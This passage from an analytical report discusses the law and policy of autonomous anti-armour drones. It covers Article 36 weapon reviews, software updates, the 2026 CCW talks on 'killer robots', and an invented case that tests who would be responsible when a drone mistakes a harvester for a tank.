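Many states have a separate duty to check whether a new weapon is lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it "in some or all circumstances". Britain, France, Ukraine and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires similar reviews as a matter of policy.

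A lawyer reviewing the weapon would first ask whether any rule bans it outright, as the cluster munitions treaty bans some munitions for its members. The lawyer would then ask whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires, in the conditions for which the army is buying it. The design of a wire-guided missile largely answers this second question, but for a drone that selects which vehicle to attack, the answer also depends on how often the software mistakes other vehicles for tanks and how many other vehicles will be present. The lawyer therefore needs test results, and the testers need to know which roads and seasons the review covers.

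Conditional approval is often the sensible result of a legal review. A lawyer might accept the drone for ten-minute searches on roads closed to civilians but reject it for use in towns. These conditions matter only if the soldier who draws the search area is told about them or the software enforces them. Even then, the lawyer cannot determine in advance whether a particular attack will be proportionate, because that depends on who is near the tank at the time.

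Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews or let anyone else check them. It also leaves the method to each state, so two states could review the same drone and reach opposite conclusions.

### When an update makes a new weapon

A shell that passed its review in 1990 still works the same way, but a drone's recognition software may change every few weeks. Retraining can also improve one ability without improving another. In tests by van Woerden and colleagues, extra training greatly improved one program's results on clear images but hardly helped in simulated snow. A lawyer who saw only the results on clear images might approve the drone for a winter campaign.

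A Department of Defense directive requires a new senior review if an approved autonomous weapon's software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so that they "substantially differ" from what the reviewers approved. The list is sensible because moving a drone from a desert to farmland can matter as much as changing its code. Legal reviews must also cover modifications. But the directive does not define "substantially", and small changes can add up.

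In the earlier invented example, an area contains 5 tanks and 200 other vehicles, and the software mistakes 2 percent of the other vehicles for tanks. If each update improves something else but raises that error rate by a tenth, the first update raises the share of detections that are wrong from 47 to 49 percent, which hardly looks substantial. After ten updates, the error rate is 5.2 percent and 70 percent of detections are wrong. Reviewers who compare each version only with the one before may never see a change large enough to stop, so they should compare each version with the one they originally approved.

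The directive calls for suitable testing of changes made after a weapon's first operational tests, with automated tools where feasible, to confirm that the changes have not weakened critical safety features. Automation makes frequent checks practical, and a fixed set of images of tractors, buses and lorries would catch the gradual decline in the example, but not a new error involving a vehicle outside the set. Developers who see the same images repeatedly may also improve the software only on those images, so testers need to keep some of them secret and add new ones.

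The Pentagon is trying to deliver software faster. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a new instruction that connects operational evaluation to a continuous process of building and releasing software. This could make weapons safer, because an army that finds its drones attacking excavators could correct the software without waiting months. But if releases come weekly, a lawyer cannot write a new opinion on each one.

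The department's rules for counter-drone weapons show how it may handle reviews of anti-armour drones. A September 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo does not cover anti-armour drones. Avoiding identical work is reasonable, but when software learns from images, testers often have to repeat much of the work to find out whether a change is material.

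A review can also go out of date even if the software hasn't changed. If an army tested its drone only in winter, when the farm machinery was in the barns, the tests won't have covered the combine harvesters that the drone will encounter in July.

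## International law and the treaty talks

An army that sends out a drone to find a target tank by itself must follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, whatever its national policy allows. No treaty deals specifically with such weapons. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), states have discussed new rules for more than a decade and still disagree on whether to make them binding.

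States hold these talks under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. Its protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and supporters of new rules want to add one on autonomous weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

### The elements of September 2026

A group of government experts spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years writing "elements of an instrument". Under its mandate, the group was not to prejudge the instrument's nature, so the elements could end up in a treaty or a non-binding document. The group adopted them by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed that day to "stop the clock", and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*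 (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

In den Bosch presented the result to the CCW's parties the following week. He called it "monumental", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. The elements characterise autonomous weapons, confirm that IHL applies to them, require control and human judgement, list ways to reduce risk, and deal with responsibility and accountability. They follow the "two-tier" approach of banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the others, which a group of states had supported in ICT4Peace's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025).

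The bans add little to existing law. The one most relevant to attacks on armour, as worded in December 2025, forbids using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. A commander who has no idea how much civilian traffic shares a road with the tanks would have trouble meeting that test, but would already have trouble under the rule against indiscriminate attacks.

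The elements are not legally binding. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that they create no new obligations and that even the sentences containing "must" apply to each state only as far as its existing duties go. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye also opposed any use of the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Other governments joined the consensus because they wanted the work to be a step towards such a treaty.

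### What changed after December

The group had worked from a "rolling text" that the chair revised repeatedly. The table compares the version dated 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*) with the changes that the chair, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch described in 2026.

| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Changes by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | A weapon that "can" identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a human set the target parameters | "Is capable of" replaces "can"; a new sentence covers a specific group of targets that people have chosen |
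| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", to comply with international law | "Control and human judgment", to comply with the law that applies in armed conflict |
| Area, time and number of attacks | Limits on duration, area and number of engagements, within a defined perimeter | Area and time stayed, without figures; a draft from the final week omitted the number of engagements |
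| Targets | Limits on types of target; use only against "military objects" | The chair had removed the restriction to military targets by July |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | References removed |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference removed |
| Manufacture and transfer | States to refrain from both if a weapon cannot be used lawfully | Paragraph removed |

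Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support. Austria complained more diplomatically that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

Human Rights Watch lists the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the losses from the final text, but the December draft didn't contain them either. The chair had added them by July, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), and they were gone again in September. They would have been useful for anti-armour weapons, because recognition software can become much less accurate when conditions differ from those it was trained on. The chair says the final text still requires that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

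**Human control** caused the longest arguments. Israel objected that the single phrase "human judgment and control" could make readers think a person must control the weapon throughout its operation. It preferred "control and human judgment", and Greece accepted the change although it preferred the old wording. Singapore opposed a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon operates. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from earlier that week, records Singapore's delegate giving the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and nobody could meaningfully intervene.

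Singapore's example of a ship under attack suits defence against missiles but applies poorly to attacks on tanks. A drone searching for a tank several kilometres away can usually wait for a person to decide, provided it still has a communications link. Wording that suits the ship therefore gives the drone's user more freedom than the task requires.

The ICRC agreed that international humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. On this view, a planner who confines a drone to a closed road for ten minutes may exercise enough control without a video link, while an operator watching a frozen video feed may not. The standard is sensible, but it depends on what the planner knew, which is harder for outsiders to check than whether someone pressed a button.

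The text that delegates discussed that week gave no figures for its limits on area and duration. The ICRC pointed out that two provisions were already qualified by the word "can", so a user had to be able to apply the listed limits but did not necessarily have to apply them. Bangladesh feared that such wording would make safeguards optional. Canada, by contrast, said that the measures should depend on the context and were not cumulative obligations. If Canada's reading prevails, a commander could limit the search area, leave the duration open and still say that the attack followed the elements.

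Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked the chair to restore the limit on the number of engagements. A separate limit would require someone to count the attacks across all the drones in an operation, though some delegations evidently considered it redundant because a limit on the operation's scale might already include it.

### Why the manufacture paragraph disappeared

The December draft said that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. It allowed them to keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures.

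In den Bosch removed the paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. He added that the subject could return in later negotiations. Austria, Brazil, the Philippines and New Zealand regretted the decision but accepted the package. Cuba said it was troubled, and Chile asked for its concern to be recorded. Armenia and India wanted the text to address the risk of weapons being diverted to someone other than the intended buyer.

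The removal matters less than these reactions suggest, because the paragraph covered only weapons that can never be used lawfully. A government that wanted to export a self-selecting drone could argue that the buyer might use it lawfully in an empty desert. The paragraph probably would not have stopped the American sale of CBU-105s to Saudi Arabia either, since the bomb can be used against a tank column far from any village. A rule based on how a particular buyer was likely to use the weapon would have been much stricter. Even so, the paragraph would have required sellers to ask whether a weapon had any lawful use. Article 36 requires states to review new weapons that they develop or acquire, but not weapons that they only sell.

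### Three anti-armour weapons under the text

On 4 September, Robert in den Bosch read out the group's understanding that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on its main function or intended purpose. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them.

He then explained the phrase "specific group of targets", to which he had added the word "specific". Nigeria welcomed that change in another United Nations transcript. The phrase means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. It does not include a category within which the system decides what to attack, and a weapon that chooses from such a category still falls within the characterisation. The American directive makes almost the same distinction between a selected formation and a model of tank.

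A drone whose software selects which vehicle to strike is clearly an autonomous weapon under this text, even if its crew drew the search area and loaded a list of permitted vehicles.

**A drone with target lock** is not normally covered, because a person has chosen the vehicle and the drone only follows it. The exception is a drone that also contains software for finding targets. If the manufacturer has switched that software off, as with the HX-2s in Ukraine, the American directive might class the drone as semi-autonomous. The chair's emphasis on capability suggests that it would count as autonomous, though a manufacturer could argue that a drone is not capable of something its software currently prevents. The treatment of disabled software could decide whether many future drones are covered.

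A sensor-fuzed munition is the hardest to classify. It can select a vehicle and fire at it with no further human action, so it meets the characterisation. But if the gunner fires it at a tank company that a scout has just identified, people have determined the specific group of targets, and the new sentence seems to exclude it. The same shell would meet the characterisation again if the gunner fired it into a wood where there might be tanks. This is hard to reconcile with a definition based on capability, since the shell's capabilities are the same in both cases. The chair said only that the two sentences should be read together and consistently.

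The text is probably better read as covering the munition, because the munition does not recognise the tank company as a unit and will fire at anything beneath it that matches the stored pattern, including a farmer's lorry that has joined the column. The chair's example of a "particular formation" supports the other reading, and states that own these shells have an interest in that reading.

The next table shows which limits would make a practical difference if states treated them as obligations. It uses the December draft where the later wording is uncertain.

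| Weapon | Within the characterisation? | Limits that would change its use |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor-fuzed munition | Probably, but arguably not when fired at an identified formation | Few: its fall already restricts area and time, and it has a self-destruction mechanism |
| Drone with target lock | No, unless it can also select targets itself | None, although ordinary IHL applies |
| Drone that picks its own vehicle | Yes | Defined area, duration, types of target and number of attacks; no significant change to the mission without a human |

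The December draft also required that people be able to deactivate an autonomous weapon in time "and/or" that it contain a mechanism such as self-destruction. A drone without a radio could meet this requirement by destroying itself when its search time ran out, but that would not protect a bus driver who pulled up beside a tank ten minutes into a permitted thirty-minute search. The draft did not cover drones with target lock, so it would not help when such a drone flies towards a chosen tank for two minutes after its link has failed.

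The chair made one drafting change relevant to software updates, replacing words such as "substantially" with "material" throughout the text. He said "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous, but "material" does not seem much clearer, because reviewers would still have to decide when a series of small updates adds up to a material change.

### The ICRC's proposal and the tank's crew

The ICRC endorsed the chair's July draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted two additions. One would ban the development and use of autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The other would limit all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

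The ICRC supports the ban partly because it finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not create a significant risk of violations. The risk arises because the weapon's sensors would have to recognise civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also fears that police forces would use such weapons, and that criminals and armed groups would acquire them.

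The second proposal deals with objects whose status changes. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. Tanks rarely change status like this, and the ICRC lists them with missiles, military radars and warships as examples of targets it would still allow. The ICRC says earlier versions of the chair's text included this restriction, and cites the December draft. But that draft uses the term "military objects", which is vaguer and might include a lorry that an army had just borrowed.

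Under the ICRC's rules, anti-armour weapons could therefore still select their own targets, but only tanks and similar vehicles. A commander could not add supply lorries, even though cutting off a column's fuel can be as effective as destroying its tanks. Pickups with mounted guns would lead to disputes, since the gun is military but the pickup may have been in civilian use a week earlier. The rule would also not prevent recognition errors, because an old tank displayed in a town square would still match the target profile.

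A tank's crew, usually three or four people, pose a larger difficulty, and the ICRC's working paper does not discuss them. Read literally, its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people does not apply, because the weapon reacts to the vehicle's shape and heat and would attack an empty tank just as readily. The crew are also normally combatants whom the enemy may lawfully attack.

Two of the reasons for banning autonomous weapons aimed at people also apply to tank crews. The first is that people can surrender or be wounded, and a sensor that recognises a tank does not detect whether its crew has done so or been hurt. The second is the moral objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill, which seems to hold even when the people are inside a tank. Campaigners who rely mainly on that objection need a further reason for accepting autonomous attacks on crewed tanks.

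There is a reasonable but partial case for the ICRC's line between autonomous weapons that target people and those that target tanks. Soldiers on foot and civilians look alike to a sensor, so a weapon that targets people endangers everyone in the area, while one that targets tanks endangers mainly those in or near a tank. The line therefore protects far more people than it leaves exposed, and soldiers can get out of a tank and move away from it. It does not protect a gunner who is too badly wounded to climb out. Only someone watching the tank could do that, and only if the wounds or a signal were visible from outside.

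The wording would also matter for software. A drone that detected the warmth of soldiers beside a vehicle to confirm that the vehicle was in service might be "triggered by the presence" of persons and therefore banned. A drone that broke off its attack when it detected people would not be banned, because their presence would stop the attack. Any final text should make this distinction explicit, or a cautious lawyer might advise a manufacturer to leave out a people detector that could save lives.

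### The case for binding rules

Austria told the parties in September that without common rules, a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. For example, an anti-armour drone that selects its own targets could fall into different categories under different national policies. Each government can then say that it keeps humans in control and be right by its own definition.

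Binding limits would also give soldiers specific rules to check an attack against. The duty to take feasible precautions doesn't specify how long a drone may search after the last reconnaissance flight. A treaty could require every attack order to state a maximum time and area, even if it let the commander choose the figures. According to the ICRC, the measures in the September text reflect what armed forces already do with existing weapons. If so, careful armies would lose little by accepting rules that make careless armies change their practice.

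Supporters consider the matter urgent because rules are easier to agree on before armies depend on a weapon. Panama said that the talks had begun as a preventive measure but that such weapons were now in use. It also argued that without human control, nobody could determine who was responsible for a violation. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, up from 42 that had joined a statement to that effect a year earlier. By 5 September, Human Rights Watch counted 76, of which 70 are parties to the CCW. Those 70 make up 55 percent of its members, which would be enough if it decided by majority.

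### The case for existing law

Russia told the same September meeting that international law, including IHL, already applies fully to weapons that use AI. It sees no convincing argument for additional precautionary bans or restrictions. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose its form. It also says autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce the humanitarian harm of war. The United States has also argued in the talks that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians.

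Autonomous anti-armour weapons may reduce harm to civilians. An artillery battery that cannot see a tank may fire dozens of unguided shells at the field around it, and those that miss can hit a nearby farmhouse. A drone that finds the tank and hits it with one warhead may be much safer for the people in that farmhouse. Nobody proposes to ban unguided shells, so a treaty that banned the drone could leave the commander using them instead.

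However, the best evidence of greater precision in Ukraine comes from drones with target lock. A person chooses the target, so these drones mostly fall outside the characterisation, and a treaty based on it would not cover them. Nobody has published comparable hit rates for drones that choose their own targets. The humanitarian argument therefore supports guidance much better than autonomous target selection, although such selection may eventually prove accurate too.

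Opponents can also point out that compliance with a treaty would be hard to verify. The dispute over the Kargu-2 showed that nobody can tell from wreckage alone who or what chose the target. States that obeyed the rules might then face enemies who only claimed to. Türkiye wanted it on record that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data, which are among the things an inspector would most want to see. But compliance with existing law is just as hard to verify, so this objection weakens confidence in any set of rules and does not show that the present ones are sufficient. If each state chooses its own form of control, that includes Russia, whose experimental drone killed three civilians at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

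A more persuasive objection is that fixed wording becomes outdated. Britain warned the group against concentrating on human responsibility at a single moment, because testing, training and mission planning also control what a weapon does. A rule requiring an operator's approval in the last seconds before an attack might protect people today but prevent a safer arrangement in ten years. This is a good argument for letting a later conference revise the limits, but a weaker one against requiring any.

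### The vote and the Review Conference

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. According to an ICRC statement reported by A News, it expressed a call by 163 states "to negotiate an instrument". A year earlier, 156 states had voted for a resolution that Stop Killer Robots (2025) criticised as "modest" because it did not reflect most states' wish to start negotiations urgently. Support grew slightly even though the new resolution apparently went further. Such resolutions don't bind states, and "an instrument" need not be a treaty, so some of the 163 states may not support binding rules.

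The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva the following month. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The proposal failed because the conference required consensus.

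The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. An expert group has two years to "elaborate" an instrument and may recommend what legal form it should take, including a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The change of verb may make little difference to the daily work, since the experts will have to argue over the text clause by clause either way, but it allows a government to take part for two years and then say it never agreed to negotiate a treaty.

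Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (*Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, carried by WFTV).

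Both descriptions are fair. The parties have moved from discussing elements to drafting an instrument, which they had not managed in more than ten years. But the states that blocked a negotiating mandate in November can also block a binding protocol in 2028, and the compromise gives them no new reason to agree. Within the CCW, the most likely result seems to be a non-binding text that repeats the September elements.

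States that want more could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the ban on cluster munitions did. Russia says moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. A treaty without the main military powers would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons. It might still influence some governments that don't join, as the cluster munitions treaty seems to have influenced the United Arab Emirates.

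Whichever route states choose, armies will buy and modify anti-armour drones in the meantime. If the Ukrainian developer known as Walrus is right, drones that select their own targets will be in wider use well before the expert group's mandate ends.

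## Responsibility for a wrong attack

On a July afternoon, scouts find five enemy tanks in a farming district. A commander sends a drone to search the fields around them for thirty minutes and destroy one tank. The drone selects its own target, though an operator watches its video and can call off the attack. After 25 minutes, the software labels a combine harvester on rubber tracks as a tank. The drone dives and six seconds later kills the farmer at the wheel.

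This case is invented, and its numbers come from the earlier example of false detections. In tests, the software had mistaken 2 percent of other vehicles for tanks, which in this area would make about 18 percent of its detections wrong. The commander had read the test report and knew the risk. He did not know that the tests took place in winter, when the harvesters were in barns. The officials who approved the weapon knew this, but they did not know where he would send it. The manufacturer knew that its training images included hardly any harvesters.

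### State, criminal and civil responsibility

Three bodies of law could apply to the farmer's death, and a claim that fails under one may succeed under another.

| Kind of responsibility | Who answers | What the accuser must prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state whose forces attacked | Conduct attributable to the state broke an international obligation | The state owes reparation, normally to another state |
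| Criminal guilt | An individual | The person committed a crime with the required state of mind | Punishment |
| Civil liability | A government, company or person | Usually, carelessness or a defective product caused the harm | Damages for the family |

The state is the easiest of these to hold responsible. It answers for what its soldiers do on duty, even if they disobey orders, so it makes no difference whether the operator, the commander or the software made the mistake. But the farmer's government would still have to show a breach, and killing a civilian by mistake is not automatically one. It would have to argue that the army failed to take feasible precautions. It would have a fairly strong argument, because the scouts' information was at least 25 minutes old and nobody had tested the drone around harvest machinery. If the army had tested the drone in July and sent a scout for a second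 look, there might be no breach and the state would owe nothing.

Even a strong legal claim can take years to resolve. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

The December 2025 draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) makes states, parties to a conflict and individuals responsible "for their decisions with regard to LAWS", and states that nobody can transfer this responsibility to a machine. An army therefore could not defend itself by blaming the software. But because the wording covers decisions, it leaves open who is responsible if every decision was reasonable and the weapon still killed a farmer.

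### Why intent is hard to prove

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The accused must mean to cause the result or be aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have generally read this as excluding recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk).

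Nobody in this case meant to attack a farmer. To convict the operator, a prosecutor would have to prove that she recognised the harvester and let the drone continue when she had time to stop it. She had six seconds at most. If she was looking away, she was careless but did not intend the death.

The commander knew there was an 18 percent chance of a wrong attack, which is well short of knowing that one would happen. But if his brigade flew twenty missions like this one and the errors were independent, three or four drones would hit the wrong vehicle on average, and the chance of at least one wrong attack would be about 98 percent. Whoever authorised all twenty missions could be almost certain that some drone would attack the wrong vehicle, even though this was unlikely on any single mission.

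A prosecutor could argue that this amounts to awareness of what will happen in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the brigade directed every mission at tanks, and that artillery officers also know some of their shells will miss. The defence probably has the better argument under present law. The comparison with artillery is imperfect, however, because the drone steered itself at the harvester rather than missing what it was aimed at.

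Honest mistakes made without autonomous weapons raise the same difficulty. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military's inquiry found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but General Joseph Votel, who announced the findings, said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Sixteen people received disciplinary or administrative measures, and none faced criminal charges. Removing the human from the choice of target therefore widens an existing gap in criminal law.

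### Recklessness and command responsibility

Some criminal rules require less than intent. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to "wilfully" attack civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not simple negligence.

The commander would be much more likely to be convicted under this rule if he had let the drone search the whole district, where 47 percent of its detections would be wrong, merely to avoid asking the scouts where the tanks were. Instead, he confined it to the quarter where the scouts had found the tanks. The remaining risk of a wrong attack may have been too high for a July afternoon, but a court would have difficulty finding him reckless for accepting it. The rule may also, perversely, make a commander who never opened the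 test report harder to convict than one who read it, unless the prosecutor can show that he avoided it on purpose.

National law can cover carelessness as well. The American military code, for instance, includes the offences of dereliction of duty and negligent homicide. But under national law, the army or government that ordered the attack decides whether to prosecute.

Command responsibility deals with a superior's failure to control other people. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I require commanders to prevent and suppress breaches by their subordinates. A superior may be guilty if he knew, or had information from which he should have concluded, that a subordinate was going to commit a breach, and he did not take all feasible measures to stop it. If operators had repeatedly recognised farm vehicles and let drones hit them, and the commander had received reports of this, the doctrine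 could cover his failure to act.

Command responsibility does not cover a wrong attack caused by a drone's software error, because a drone is not a subordinate in law. If the operator did nothing wrong, no person committed a breach that the commander could have prevented, and a prosecutor would have to rely on the commander's own order. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, uses command responsibility as the legal basis for spreading accountability across units that rely on AI targeting. That works for duties to train and supervise people, but it does not make a commander criminally liable for a software error merely because he was in charge.

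### The officials and the manufacturer

The officials who approved the drone are less directly connected to the death. A prosecutor would have to prove that they knew of a serious danger, approved the weapon anyway and thereby contributed to this attack. If they had seen only good results from winter tests, they would say that the commander chose to fly it in July. If they had approved it only for winter and nobody told the commander, the fault would lie with whoever failed to pass on that condition. The state would find it harder to shift the blame. If it is a party to Additional Protocol I, it must review new weapons, and failing to do so properly would be a separate breach even if no individual committed a crime.

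The family might have a better chance of winning damages from the manufacturer. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) discuss civil liability for systems that act without approval, including autonomous weapons. They note that negligence law requires the defendant to foresee the kind of harm, but not exactly how it comes about. The manufacturer could not escape liability simply because nobody could have predicted that the drone would choose this harvester, since an attack on a civilian vehicle is the kind of harm to expect from a drone that selects vehicles. They also cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

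These principles apply in peacetime and carry much less weight in war. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed claims over the airliner shot down by the *Vincennes*, brought against both the government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. American law preserves the government's immunity for its forces' combat activities in wartime, and the court held that this also blocked the claims against the companies. The same rule would very probably block a claim by the farmer's family in an American court.

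California sued the OpenAI Foundation in November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. Blycha and colleagues observe that the suit tests how much protection AI companies must provide. But it concerns alleged cyberattacks, and a ruling for California would not remove the special protection for combat.

The army might have a simpler claim. If the manufacturer had promised that the drone could distinguish tanks from farm machinery and concealed that the images were missing, the army could sue for breach of contract. Any damages would go to the army, which would not have to share them with the family.

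### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people normally blame a machine's maker or operator for what it does because that person can predict and control it. If a machine changes its behaviour by learning, neither the maker nor the operator may be able to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that no one then has enough control to be fairly blamed, and that society must either do without such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

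In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons, ruling out each party that might be held responsible. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong target, and they do not control its later choices. The commander's orders do not determine those choices either, so blaming the commander is unfair. Blaming the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

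Sparrow was writing about machines far more independent than the drone in the farm case, which only matches images to labels. People chose its training images, threshold and search area, and each choice helped cause the error. But the case contains a different kind of gap, because no one person had all the information needed to foresee the error. The commander knew the error rate, the officials knew the season of the tests, and the manufacturer knew what the images lacked. Anyone who knew all three facts would have had good reason not to use the drone at harvest time. An army could close much of this gap by requiring its officials and suppliers to tell commanders when a test result no longer applies.

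One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that people who deploy a weapon knowing its error rate are responsible for that choice, even if they cannot predict which vehicle it will hit. This is convincing when the rate is known and high. A commander who accepts a 47 percent chance of a wrong attack cannot reasonably claim to be surprised when the drone attacks the harvester. The reply is weaker when the rate comes from tests that did not resemble the battlefield, because the commander then did not know the risk he was taking. Nor is a responsible commander always to blame for a wrong attack. If the tanks were shelling a village and the drone was the safest way to stop them, he may have been right to launch it, though he would still be responsible for that decision.

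Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the expert group, argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That claim is too strong if it means that a person must approve each target, because a court can judge the commander's choice of area, time and weapon. But those choices are different from a decision to kill the farmer, which no human made.

Another reply is that states should pay for the harm without anyone having to prove fault. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a version of this in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), borrowing from the civil law on dangerous activities. Her later article *War Torts* (2022) proposes that states pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks as well as unlawful ones. The farmer's family would then not have to prove who knew about the harvesters.

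Such a rule could also change how armies plan. If a state owed a hypothetical 100,000 dollars for each wrong attack, an 18 percent risk would cost it about 18,000 dollars per mission on average. If fresh reconnaissance let the commander halve the number of other vehicles in the search area, the risk would fall to 10 percent. The state would save about 8,000 dollars per mission, which could pay for a scout drone.

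States have not accepted this rule, and an enemy government is unlikely to pay voluntarily while the war continues. The family would still have to prove whose drone it was. A rich state might also treat the payments as an ordinary cost, particularly if they were small. After the Kunduz attack, the United States paid 6,000 dollars for each person killed, as condolence rather than an admission of liability. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, could discourage organisations from using AI agents if they cannot manage or insure the risk, though some discouragement would be welcome for a weapon that attacks harvesters.

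Compensation also does not condemn anyone. If the commander had been reckless, paying the family would not be a good reason to drop the prosecution.

### Changing one fact

If the drone had asked for approval and the operator had approved the target, a person would have chosen to attack the harvester, but her honest belief that it was a tank would still be a defence to a charge of intentionally attacking civilians. If the video clearly showed the driver's cab and the wide cutting bar, she was at least careless. If it showed a blur labelled "tank", automation bias may explain her decision better than personal carelessness does, and investigators should ask how many targets her unit expected her to approve each hour.

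The Cove describes an imagined strike in which a commander has ninety seconds to judge a recommendation that an ally's software has given a confidence score of 0.94. He has not met the analysts behind it, and his legal officer has thirty seconds to advise him. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Adding an approval step makes it easier to find someone to blame, but that person may not be the one who could most easily have prevented a death.

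If the link had failed before the drone chose the harvester, the operator could not have stopped the attack and would bear little responsibility. Responsibility would then depend mainly on the instructions for a lost link. If the commander had allowed the drone to keep searching without contact, he would have to justify accepting the extra danger. If he had set it to break off and the software failed to follow that setting, the fault would probably lie with the manufacturer or the testers. The state's position would hardly change, since it is responsible for all of its own personnel.

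A software update would help the commander most. Suppose that a week earlier the manufacturer had released a new version that found more tanks under trees but also mistook more harvesters for tanks. The 2 percent in the test report would describe software that was no longer on the drone. Investigators would ask who released the update, who decided that it needed no new tests and whether anyone told the commander.

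Under the December draft, states should review modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. A manufacturer that measured only how much better the weapon had become at finding tanks might miss such an impact. The Cove suggests that units flag recommendations from a recently updated model. The flag would require fuller records and could trigger a review afterwards, but it would not stop a strike. It would also make ignorance a much weaker excuse for the commander.

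### Records and investigations

All of these questions depend on records, and investigators would need several kinds.

| Record | What it could establish | Where it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Order, search area, time limit and scouts' reports | What the commander decided and knew | Headquarters |
| Software version and settings | Whether the drone ran what officials had approved | The drone, and the launch site if someone kept a copy |
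| Last images, labels and scores | What the software detected | The drone, and the control station if the link worked |
| Recording of the operator's screen and commands | What she saw and did | The control station |
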